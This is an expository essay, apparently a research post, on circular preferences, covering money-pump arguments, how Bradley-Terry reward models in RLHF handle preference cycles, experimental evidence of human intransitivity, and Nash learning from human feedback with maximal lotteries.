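Philosophers assume that the victim knows every offer in advance, but a real AI system often won't. Thornley later became less convinced that this assumption suits predictions about AI, and accepted that without it there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences. So the dean's simplest scheme may be the most relevant one for AI, even though it is a poor test of rationality.

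One case between circles and simple gaps is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C. Suppose it first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, it can pay a cent to get B and another cent to get A. An agent that foresees this knows that taking C leads to A less 2 cents, so it takes A. It would even pay a cent to take A at the start, although it might have taken C if no further offers had followed. It would then be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with a result it likes less than another it could have had.

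### How much is immunity worth?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument for expected utility into three claims and rejects them all. The claims are that an agent who violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump, that advanced AI won't be open to one, and that knowing this would help us predict what such a system will do.

The first claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 0.01% risk. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, though its choices look strange. This doesn't help an agent with circular preferences, because Bales accepts that there are exploitability arguments for transitivity.

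The second claim matters more for cyclic preferences. Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce a Condorcet cycle. Successive governments in a democracy may also form a cycle, with the first preferring X to Y, the second Y to Z, and the third Z to X. Bales offers these examples only as suggestive, and they are fairly weak. A board that could produce a cycle may never have done so, and a chair who controls the agenda can stop anyone from leading the board through one.

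The better part of the case compares advantages and disadvantages. To exploit a system's circular preferences, someone has to know them, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved, such as a rare mineral. Someone who wants to rob an AI system can also lie to it, threaten it, or trade shares with it while knowing more about the market, and transitive preferences don't protect against any of these. Events can lead an agent round a circle without any exploiter, as they do Omohundro's traveller, but Bales thinks this justifies only a limited immunity.

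Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as improving the system's financial reasoning. And maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes more computation than any agent can manage. This second drawback is a much stronger objection to satisfying all four axioms than to avoiding circles, because an agent that gives each option a single fixed score, however crude, has no circles and needs little computation.

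Bales ends up with the weaker prediction that training and competition will push advanced AI towards immunity to exploitation, above all in situations that it often meets and where the risk is serious. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues for such a force, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure towards coherence but no proof that advanced AI must be coherent. This seems right, and it gives a reason to expect few circles among things that a system trades all the time, such as money or computing time. It gives much less reason to expect no circle among three replies to a patient, because nobody makes money by swapping one reply for another.

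Bales's objection to the third claim is again the problem of redescription. If the options are described finely enough, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

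The prediction therefore has content only if we assume something about what the agent cares about. Suppose someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. They keep returning to the same shirt, but each dollar gets them the color they want that day. Now suppose they have a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday. They swap it for a yellow ticket, then for a green one, then pay a dollar to swap back to red. If they care only about their money and what they wear on Monday, they have paid a dollar for nothing.

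### Would an agent repair its own circle?

An agent might also remove the circle from its own preferences. According to the same Arbital article, even an "incoherent collection of shifting drives and desires" may notice that it is wasting money and change itself, and if it doesn't, its programmers may intervene.

It is not obvious that the agent has a reason to do this. The candidate who pays three bribes of $20 ends up with A less $60 and would rather have A, so they seem to have lost out. But they also see each of the three swaps as an improvement, and it is unclear why they should trust the one preference against the swaps and ignore the three in favour.

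A similar problem arises for an agent that considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. It can swap one apple for $2, and the $2 for two apples, without thinking it has gained or lost. Its judgements then seem to imply that one apple is as good as two, or as two hundred. If every outcome is as good as every other, the agent has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

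The candidate has a reason to stop going round the cycle. They prefer the result of each of the three trades, but to conclude that the whole trip is an improvement they would have to assume transitivity, which their preferences don't obey. Their only preference that directly compares A with A less $60 favours A, so they have lost something by their own standards.

This isn't yet a reason to give up any of the three preferences. The candidate could stop dealing with the dean, or refuse to pay for a contract they have already held. An AI system could adopt a similar rule, or its programmers could add one. The rule would prevent the simplest losses, but the preferences would still be circular.

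Bales describes what happens if an agent goes further and builds a successor with transitive preferences. The successor has to lack at least one of the agent's preferences, and it will then spend resources on something that the agent considers a step backwards. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can reverse any one of these:

| Preference reversed | Successor's ranking, best first | What the successor would pay to do |
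|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | Give up A for B |
| B over C | C, A, B | Give up B for C |
| C over A | A, B, C | Give up C for A |

By the agent's preferences, every payment in the last column buys something worse. This is a problem only if the agent cares about what happens after its successor takes over, but an agent that builds a successor usually does. It then has to weigh these wasted payments against the losses the circle would cause. If exploiters are rare, it may lose less by keeping the circle.

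The money pump doesn't show which preference the diner should give up. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and any of them would stop the diner from paying to trade in circles. Three of the six reverse only one of the diner's preferences, so changing as little as possible still leaves three options. The diner could drop the weakest preference, but a weak preference isn't always mistaken. And if the diner changes preferences in response to exploitation, the one dropped may simply be the one that exploiters found easiest to use.

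The choice matters a lot when the circle concerns something serious. An AI system that shared Rachels's judgements about the 26 pains could break the circle by giving up one of the 25 steps, or by deciding, as Huemer does, that the long mild pain is worse than the year of agony. Either change could make it immune to the pump. But a system that made the second change would put someone through a year of agony to spare them a sufficiently long pain that is barely worse than being unconscious.

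## What does a reward model do with circular judgements?

An agent that wants to remove a circle from its preferences has to choose which preference to give up, but in standard RLHF nobody makes that choice. Developers fit one score to each response, and because scores can't form a circle, they fail to reproduce at least one of the raters' verdicts. Which one can depend on how often each pair happened to be compared.

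### How developers fit the scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

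In the usual design that Lambert describes, the score comes from a small extra layer that reads the language model's internal state at the last token of the response. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.41 if the model gave the chosen response a probability of two thirds, and 1.10 if the probability was one third. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

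The formula requires preferences to be consistent in strength as well as in order. It sets the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B equal to *r*(A) − *r*(B), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair. The odds for A over C must then be 4 to 1, so 80% of raters must prefer A to C.

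In a cycle, most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) names two key assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, that preferences are transitive and that they depend only on differences in reward. It argues that both fail in practice.

### What happens to a two-thirds circle

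Suppose raters are split equally among the rankings that Alan, Betty and Chico had: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

If raters compare each pair of responses 90 times and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by 60 to 30, each response wins 90 of its 180 comparisons. The reward model then fits the data best by giving all three the same score. Raising A's score would improve the fit to the comparisons with B but worsen the fit to those with C by more.

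These scores reveal almost nothing about the circle. Raters who tossed a coin for each pair would produce the same scores, and so would a single doctor who always judged A over B, B over C and C over A. The average loss is 0.69, the same as for coin tosses, while a model that predicted each pair separately could reduce it to 0.64. A developer who sees three equal scores can't tell whether the raters saw no difference between the responses, disagreed with one another, or judged in a circle.

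Now suppose the raters compare A with B 360 times and each of the other pairs 90 times, with the same two-thirds splits. The fitted scores are about 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B:

| | Share of raters who agree | Predicted, all pairs sampled equally | Predicted, A–B sampled four times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 61% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 44% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 44% |

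The scores now rank A first, C second and B last. No rater holds that ranking. It contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one. Only the number of times raters saw each pair has changed, not their opinions. A wins 270 of its 450 comparisons because most of them are against B, which it usually beats.

The next stage of training can magnify these accidental differences in score. RLHF rewards high-scoring responses, but usually also penalises the system for moving away from the model it started as. Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1. If the scores are equal, the probabilities don't change. With the scores from the uneven sample,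 the system gives A about 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%, even though two thirds of raters prefer C to A.

### Counting wins

When raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model's scores rank responses by their average win rate, a rule much older than reward models. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had, since otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. Because all responses face the same opponents equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

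This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the Borda ranking, so RLHF without the penalty picks the Borda winner. The match no longer holds when raters see some pairs more often than others. In the example with 360 comparisons of A and B, the three responses still have equal Borda scores, because each ranking counts once however often raters see a pair.

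A Borda count can contradict a majority even when the majority preferences aren't circular. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B has a higher average win rate than A, 70% against 60%, because all five raters prefer B to C. Scores such as 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would match every majority preference, but standard training gives B the highest score.

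The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. If we add D to the two-thirds circle, where D is a slightly worse copy of B that every rater places directly below B, the average win rates become 67% for B, 56% for A, 44% for C and 33% for D. B moves from a three-way tie to first place because it always beats D, even though two thirds of raters still prefer A to B.

A reward model resembles the Internal Aspects View in that it scores each response without reference to the alternatives. But it is trained on comparisons, and when those comparisons form a circle, the score depends partly on which alternatives were included in the training data.

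Rachels's 26 pains show how much can depend on this. Suppose one judge compares every pair using the invented weights from the earlier discussion of his series, so that the milder, longer pain is worse if the two are fewer than 20 steps apart and better if they are more than 20 steps apart. If a tie counts as half a win, the year of agony (A) wins 19.5 of its 25 comparisons and the immensely long mild pain (Z) wins 5.5. The fitted scores put pains A to F joint first and pains U to Z joint last. The judge thinks Z is better than A, the verdict most people feel surest of, but a reward model trained on all of the judge's verdicts would rank A above Z, because pairs of fairly similar pains far outnumber pairs of extremes. If the data contained only the 25 neighbouring pairs and the comparison of A with Z, all 26 scores would be equal.

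### When can any scores fit?

No scoring formula, Bradley-Terry or otherwise, can represent circular majority preferences. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) set the weakest reasonable standard for scores. Whenever more than half of a group prefer one response to another, the preferred response must have the higher score, but the scores need not predict the size of the majority. Assuming that no pair is exactly tied, they prove that such scores exist if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle.

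As explained above, a cycle rules out such scores. If there are no ties or cycles, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and numbering them from the bottom up gives the scores.

Checking every group of three responses is enough to detect cycles, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three responses.

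A group can have a favourite response even when its preferences contain a cycle. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. If every pair is sampled equally often, a Bradley-Terry model would correctly rank the fourth response first, and only its order for the other three would be partly wrong.

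Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is. For three responses, they picked the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. For larger numbers of responses they prove a theorem under these assumptions:

- There are at least three raters, and each has a strict ranking of all the responses. No individual's preferences are circular or contain ties.
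- Each rater's ranking is drawn independently of the others'.
- Either every ranking is equally likely, or the rankings follow the Luce model. In the Luce model each response has a positive weight, a rater's top response is drawn with a probability proportional to its weight, the second is drawn from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must all lie between two fixed positive limits.

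The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂*n*), where *n* is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As *n* grows, a cycle becomes nearly certain.

Three raters who each rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in eighteen. If we split 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 to the 100th power, or about 0.3%. A language model can write far more than 300 different replies to a prompt, so on these assumptions some of them will almost certainly form a cycle.

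Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance that one response beats all the others tends to zero as the number of responses, *n*, grows, falling roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* when there are three raters. They conclude that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences well.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, then two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and four fifths prefer A to C, which is transitive. If all rankings are equally likely, the population is tied on every pair, so there is no cycle in that case either. The cycles in the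 theorem appear because a fixed number of raters is a small sample, and another set of raters would produce different ones. A developer who wants to serve the whole population should want these cycles smoothed out, and a Bradley-Terry model does that.

The two-thirds circle is different because the population itself is divided into three camps, so asking more people will not remove the cycle. The theorem doesn't establish how common such divisions are. As real-world evidence of circular majorities, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 voting study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard.

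The theorem about probabilities also can't help settle the dispute over Rachels and Temkin, because it assumes that no individual has circular preferences. Rachels thinks that a single well-informed judge can rank things in a circle and be right. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that a person with such preferences would be impossible to align with, "let alone a group". The result about when scores exist doesn't need the assumption, because it holds for any set of majorities. If Rachels is right, no reward model that gives each outcome a single score could represent the truth about his 26 pains, even with a perfect judge and unlimited data.

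### Do individual people judge in circles?

Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people's preferences are transitive, mostly using experiments in which people choose between lotteries. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported violations of transitivity in 1969. The usual test since then, weak stochastic transitivity, allows for people who don't always give the same answer. It requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

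*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences with random errors could explain his results. Later experiments led to similar exchanges, in which one team found cycles and another explained them as noise.

Noise is a serious rival explanation for circular judgements because it produces many of them. A rater who truly ranks A over B over C, but judges each pair wrongly with independent probability *e*, will produce a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). With a 25% error rate, that rater would produce a cycle 19% of the time despite having no circular preferences. A rater who chose at random would do so 25% of the time.

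A person can give circular answers more often than a coin would, without making any mistakes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider someone who has several transitive rankings in mind and picks one at random for each question. If the rankings are the three from the two-thirds circle, each equally likely, the answers form a cycle one time in three (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). They prove that no other mixture of rankings gives a higher rate. The doctor comparing three replies could be doing this, judging mainly by thoroughness on one question and by kindness on the next.

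Rubinstein and Segal also warn that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone who compares options by sampling from their memories or impressions may produce few cycles without having a stable ranking.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to answer faster and make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better to them, so a slow choice is more likely to be an error. Suppose someone usually chooses X over Y. The method accepts that they really prefer X only if, for every time limit, they chose X within that limit at least as often as Y. If people do answer faster when their preference is stronger, then whenever this test succeeds, any model that explains the data must include a preference for X, however it treats noise.

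Two people in one of the experiments show how this works. Each lottery pays a sum of money with the stated probability and otherwise nothing:

| | Choice | How often | Preference confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 26 | $500 at 29% over $475 at 32% | 55% | Yes |
| | $475 at 32% over $450 at 35% | 80% | Yes |
| | $450 at 35% over $500 at 29% | 60% | No |
| Participant 27 | $400 at 41% over $425 at 38% | 65% | Yes |
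| | $425 at 38% over $450 at 35% | 90% | Yes |
| | $450 at 35% over $400 at 41% | 60% | Yes |

Participants 26 and 27 both violate weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 26's cycle may be noise, because its last preference fails the test. Every preference in participant 27's cycle passes, and no transitive ranking with random errors can account for that cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, one in which 60 people each made 960 choices and another in which 30 people each made 200. From every series of lotteries that could form a cycle, they kept those in which they could confirm the person's preference at every step. On average, 19% of these series in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were truly circular. The share for individuals ranged from about 2% to 40% in the larger experiment and from none to 50% in the smaller.

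The method could settle every step in only 21% of the possible series in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller. It confirmed 19% and 40% of the apparent violations, respectively, and left the rest undecided. The original researchers chose the lotteries to study violations of transitivity, so the violation rates are weak evidence about ordinary choices.

In the most common circles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance in return for a lot more money, which took them back to where they began. Baumann's story of Fred and his dinner and Rachels's series of pains follow the same pattern. The pattern also fits Voorhoeve's suggestion that people use a mental shortcut when options are nearly alike. Participants took an average of only 1.5 seconds per choice in the smaller experiment, and 2 seconds in the larger one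 when they had no time limit. The results are therefore good evidence that some people's quick preferences are circular, but they don't show whether people would keep those preferences after reflection.

Other experiments suggest that circular preferences are real but limited to certain people and options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to identify people who choose whichever option is more likely to give the better result. That rule resembles Muñoz's majority vote across dimensions and can produce cycles for the same reason. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers. Birnbaum (2021) used the same design with 22 people, who answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time.

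*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) still describes violations of transitivity as rare and disputed. "Rare" seems right for people in general, since most of Birnbaum's participants had transitive preferences even when choosing between lotteries designed to produce cycles. But the remaining cycles are probably not all mistakes, because some people repeat them over many sessions or make every choice in them quickly.

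### How often does human feedback on AI contain cycles?

None of these experiments measures how often circular judgements occur in human feedback on AI responses. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but the work they cite, by Rémi Munos and colleagues, proposes a training method for such preferences and does not measure how often they occur. Lotteries are a poor guide because they differ only in the prize and the chance of winning it, while replies to a patient differ in many more ways. That gives raters more opportunities to switch standards between comparisons, but it may also make the best reply more obvious.

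Ordinary training data often can't show whether a cycle exists. If raters see only one pair of responses for each prompt, there is no third response to complete a cycle. If a rater ranks several responses, the pairs taken from that ranking are always transitive, even if the same rater would have produced a cycle when comparing two at a time. If different people judge the three pairs, a cycle may just reflect disagreement between them.

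To measure circular judgements, researchers would need the same person to compare all three pairs several times, because a rater who errs on one question in five would produce a cycle by chance in 16% of single rounds. Such tests are much cheaper with AI judges, which can answer the same question hundreds of times.

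## Can a system be trained on comparisons without giving each option a score?

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the alternative is to give each pair of responses a number. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a theory of utility that works this way, and AI researchers have since used the same mathematics to train language models.

### One number for each pair

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, describe Fishburn's theory. A function φ takes two options, p and q, and the agent prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is greater than zero. The options can be lotteries, such as an even chance of A or B. The function must meet two conditions:

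- *Skew symmetry.* φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). If p leads q by 3, then q leads p by −3, and every option ties with itself.
- *Linearity in each argument.* The value for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values for its possible results. For example, φ(½A + ½B, C) = ½φ(A, C) + ½φ(B, C), and the same holds when the lottery is in second place.

The values of φ for pairs of single options therefore determine its value for any two lotteries. That value is the sum, over all pairs of options, of φ(a, b) times the chance of drawing a from the first lottery and b from the second.

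Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). It meets both conditions because swapping p and q reverses the sign and expected utility is a probability-weighted average. Like any single score, it rules out cycles, because φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) must equal φ(A, C). Fishburn's general function doesn't have to satisfy this equation, so it allows a cycle in which φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) are all positive. His theory drops two axioms of expected utility, transitivity and independence, and restoring both gives ordinary expected utility.

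The theory is about preferences. It shows that circular preferences can have an exact mathematical form, but not that anyone ought to have them.

### Why a cycle still has a best lottery

The function can also describe a group. Suppose 80% of patients prefer reply A to reply B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This happens if 40% rank A over B over C, 20% rank B over C over A, and 40% rank C over A over B. Let φ be the majority margin, in percentage points:

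| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +60 | −20 |
| B | −60 | 0 | +20 |
| C | +20 | −20 | 0 |

Every row contains a negative number, so every reply loses to some other reply. But a random mixture of the three can avoid losing to any of them.

To see why, suppose two players each choose a lottery over the replies, with payoffs φ(p, q) for the first and −φ(p, q) for the second. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies because one player's gain is the other's loss and payoffs are linear in the probabilities. There is therefore a value *v* that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold them to, so the most the second player can guarantee is −*v*. Skew symmetry puts the players in the same position, so these two amounts must be equal, and *v* must be zero. Some lottery, called a maximal lottery, therefore has a margin of at least zero against every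 option and every other lottery, whether or not the majorities form a cycle.

In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 20 for A's rivals, 20 for B's and 60 for C's, so the lottery gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.2 and C 0.6. C gets the most because only B beats it, and B loses heavily to A. The lottery ties with each reply:

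| Rival | Chance that a patient prefers the lottery's reply |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 50% |
| B | 0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 40% = 50% |
| C | 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.6 × 50% = 50% |

No other lottery can beat it, because any other lottery's result against it is an average of these three. Choosing each reply a third of the time would be worse, since A would beat that mixture by about 57% to 43%. A standard reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would rank A first, with an average win rate of 60%, even though most patients prefer C to A.

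### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model that can give different answers to the same prompt is already a lottery over responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) presents a method for training the model towards the maximal lottery.

They replace the reward model with a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start by prompting a language model to pick the better response, then train it further on human comparisons. With enough data, the prediction for one pair doesn't depend on how often raters saw the others. In the earlier example where raters compared A with B four times as often as the other pairs, a general preference model would still predict each of the three 67% majorities.

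The next step is to find the system whose responses do best against their strongest opponent. If π is the system and π′ is any rival, the objective is

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. Subtracting one half makes this a function of Fishburn's kind, so the solution is a maximal lottery. It is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own.

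As in RLHF, developers usually want the system to stay close to the model it started as, the reference model μ. Munos and colleagues therefore change the payoff to

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a system's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on each player for its own divergence. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(*w*/τ), where *w* is the response's win rate against the system's own responses. The ideal result of RLHF has the same form, but with a fixed score in place of *w*.

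If the reference model gives the three replies to patients equal probabilities, a τ of 0.1 produces about 39% A, 17% B and 44% C. A τ of 0.01 produces 22% A, 18% B and 60% C, which is close to the maximal lottery. A strong penalty therefore produces a compromise between the lottery and the reference model.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The system writes a response to a prompt.
2. A blend of the current system and the reference model writes a second response.
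3. The preference model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first response.
4. The learning algorithm makes the first response more likely if that chance, minus one half and minus the penalty, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

### Getting the training to settle

The second step uses a blend because a system that trains only against itself can cycle among the options instead of settling. If it starts with equal shares of A, B and C, A does best, so training increases A. Once A is common, C does best, and once C is common, B does. The average of all the versions from training approaches the equilibrium, but storing and running every past version of a large language model is impractical.

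Blending in the reference model damps this movement. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest version's divergence from the equilibrium after *T* steps is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). A weaker penalty brings the equilibrium closer to the true maximal lottery but makes it slower to reach.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes an algorithm that converges faster. It makes a trial update, measures how often responses win against the updated system, and uses those win rates to make the real update from the original position. Each real update multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor below 1, such as 0.9, whereas the earlier bound shrinks only like 1/*T* after *T* updates. Random errors in the comparisons leave some residual error but don't slow the convergence.

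Both results assume that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a real language model, changing one response's probability changes others too, because they depend on the same parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for some systems with shared parameters. Under its conditions, plain self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough. The paper's method, Nash Prox, doesn't need a strong penalty because it also penalises the system for moving away from a slowly updated copy of itself. The proof still needs assumptions about how the parameters affect the probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for every neural network.

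### Separating the ranking from the cycle

To choose among ten responses, a preference model that processes two responses at once must make 45 comparisons, while a reward model processes each response once. Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a general preference model that needs less compute because it also processes each response once, representing it as a vector, a short list of numbers. A fixed formula like Fishburn's then computes a preference from any two vectors.

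If each response's vector has two numbers, it can be pictured as a direction on a clock face. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A points to twelve o'clock, B to four and C to eight, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. As with Muñoz's lists, each response's position stays the same whatever it is compared with, yet the preferences form a cycle.

But no fourth response can beat all three, because they would all have to lie in the half-turn clockwise from it, and they are spread around the whole dial. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors allow such a winner in some cases, but that for any fixed length there are cycles for which no such winner is possible. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vectors. The score can put one response clearly above the rest, while the vectors represent a cycle among the responses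 below it.

The idea behind the hybrid is that any set of pairwise preferences splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the patients' example, the average margins, counting zero against itself, are 13.3 for A, 0 for C and −13.3 for B. Differences between these averages form the transitive part, and whatever remains is cyclic:

| | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
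| A over B | 60 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |
| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

Huang and colleagues apply the same split to the logarithm of the odds instead of the margin.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses the size of the cyclic part to predict how much difference a cycle makes. The method starts with a response *x* from the reference model and replaces it with another response *y*, chosen with probability proportional to μ(*y*)e^(U(*x*, *y*)), where U is larger when people are more likely to prefer *y* to *x*. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The system's final probability for each response is the share of time the chain spends on it in the long run.

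The Markov chain settles faster when the cyclic part is smaller. With U set to the share of patients who prefer *y* to *x*, minus one half, each step in the patients' example removes at least five-sixths of the remaining distance to the long-run mixture. When the cyclic part is small, the first step almost matches RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward, and the second adds nearly all of the cycle's effect. The chain and Nash learning then give nearly the same result, which Koriyama and Liang confirm in a simulation with 20 options.

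The two methods differ when the cycle is strong. A chain that always moves to the reply most patients prefer to the current one goes from B to A to C and back to B, so it spends a third of its time on each. As shown above, A beats that mixture.

An advantage of the chain is that a user can keep asking for something better than the last response. Suppose three annotators have the circular rankings of Alan, Betty and Chico, and one of them keeps asking until their favourite appears. Independent draws from the Nash solution take three attempts on average. Moving each time to the response that most of the three prefer takes one, two or three attempts, depending on the starting point, for an average of two.

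### What maximal lotteries do well

If one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, but a standard reward model may not. In the earlier example with five raters, A beat both rivals, so the maximal lottery picks A, whereas the reward model put B first.

Near-copies don't distort the result either. When a slightly worse copy of B is added to the two-thirds circle, the maximal lottery still gives A, B and C a one-third chance each, while the reward model no longer treats them equally. The lottery never selects the copy, because everyone prefers the original. This matters for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same reply.

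Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, show that these advantages are hard to get any other way. They consider two requirements:

- *Population consistency.* If two separate groups of voters would both choose a particular lottery, the combined group would choose it too.
- *Composition consistency.* Adding close variants of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities, and the variants share the original's probability as they would if they were the only options.

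Given a few mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule without probabilities can combine population consistency with even the first half of composition consistency. These results are a strong reason to accept some randomness when pooling the votes of many people. They matter less for a single doctor whose considered judgements form a circle, because there are no separate groups of voters to combine.

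### Random answers and minority views

Choosing replies by lottery can have odd results. In the patients' example, one patient in five gets reply B, although 80% of patients prefer A to B. Two patients who ask the same question can get different replies, and whichever reply the system sends, most patients would have preferred another.

Mixtures are easier to accept when people can carry them out without chance. In an example from Brandl and Brandt's 2017 paper, a hundred delegates vote on four ways to divide a budget, and their majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal mixture gives a weight of 1/6 to each of the first two proposals, 2/3 to the third and 0 to the fourth. The delegates can average the proposals with these weights, which gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. But a doctor can't send a fifth of reply A. A new reply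 that combines the best parts of all three would be a fourth option, and patients would have to compare it with the others.

The probabilities also don't match the share of people who hold each view. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, the maximal lottery always chooses the first. Kim and colleagues point out that Nash learning and RLHF both do this when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the three-way cycle, A and C are each the favourite of 40% of patients, but the lottery gives A 20% and C 60%.

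One could instead pick a person at random and send their favourite reply, so that each group's favourite is sent in proportion to the group's size. But this needs more information than comparisons provide, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical results on every pair. Kim and colleagues propose working out which group sizes are possible given the comparisons, then choosing the probability of sending each reply to suit those sizes.

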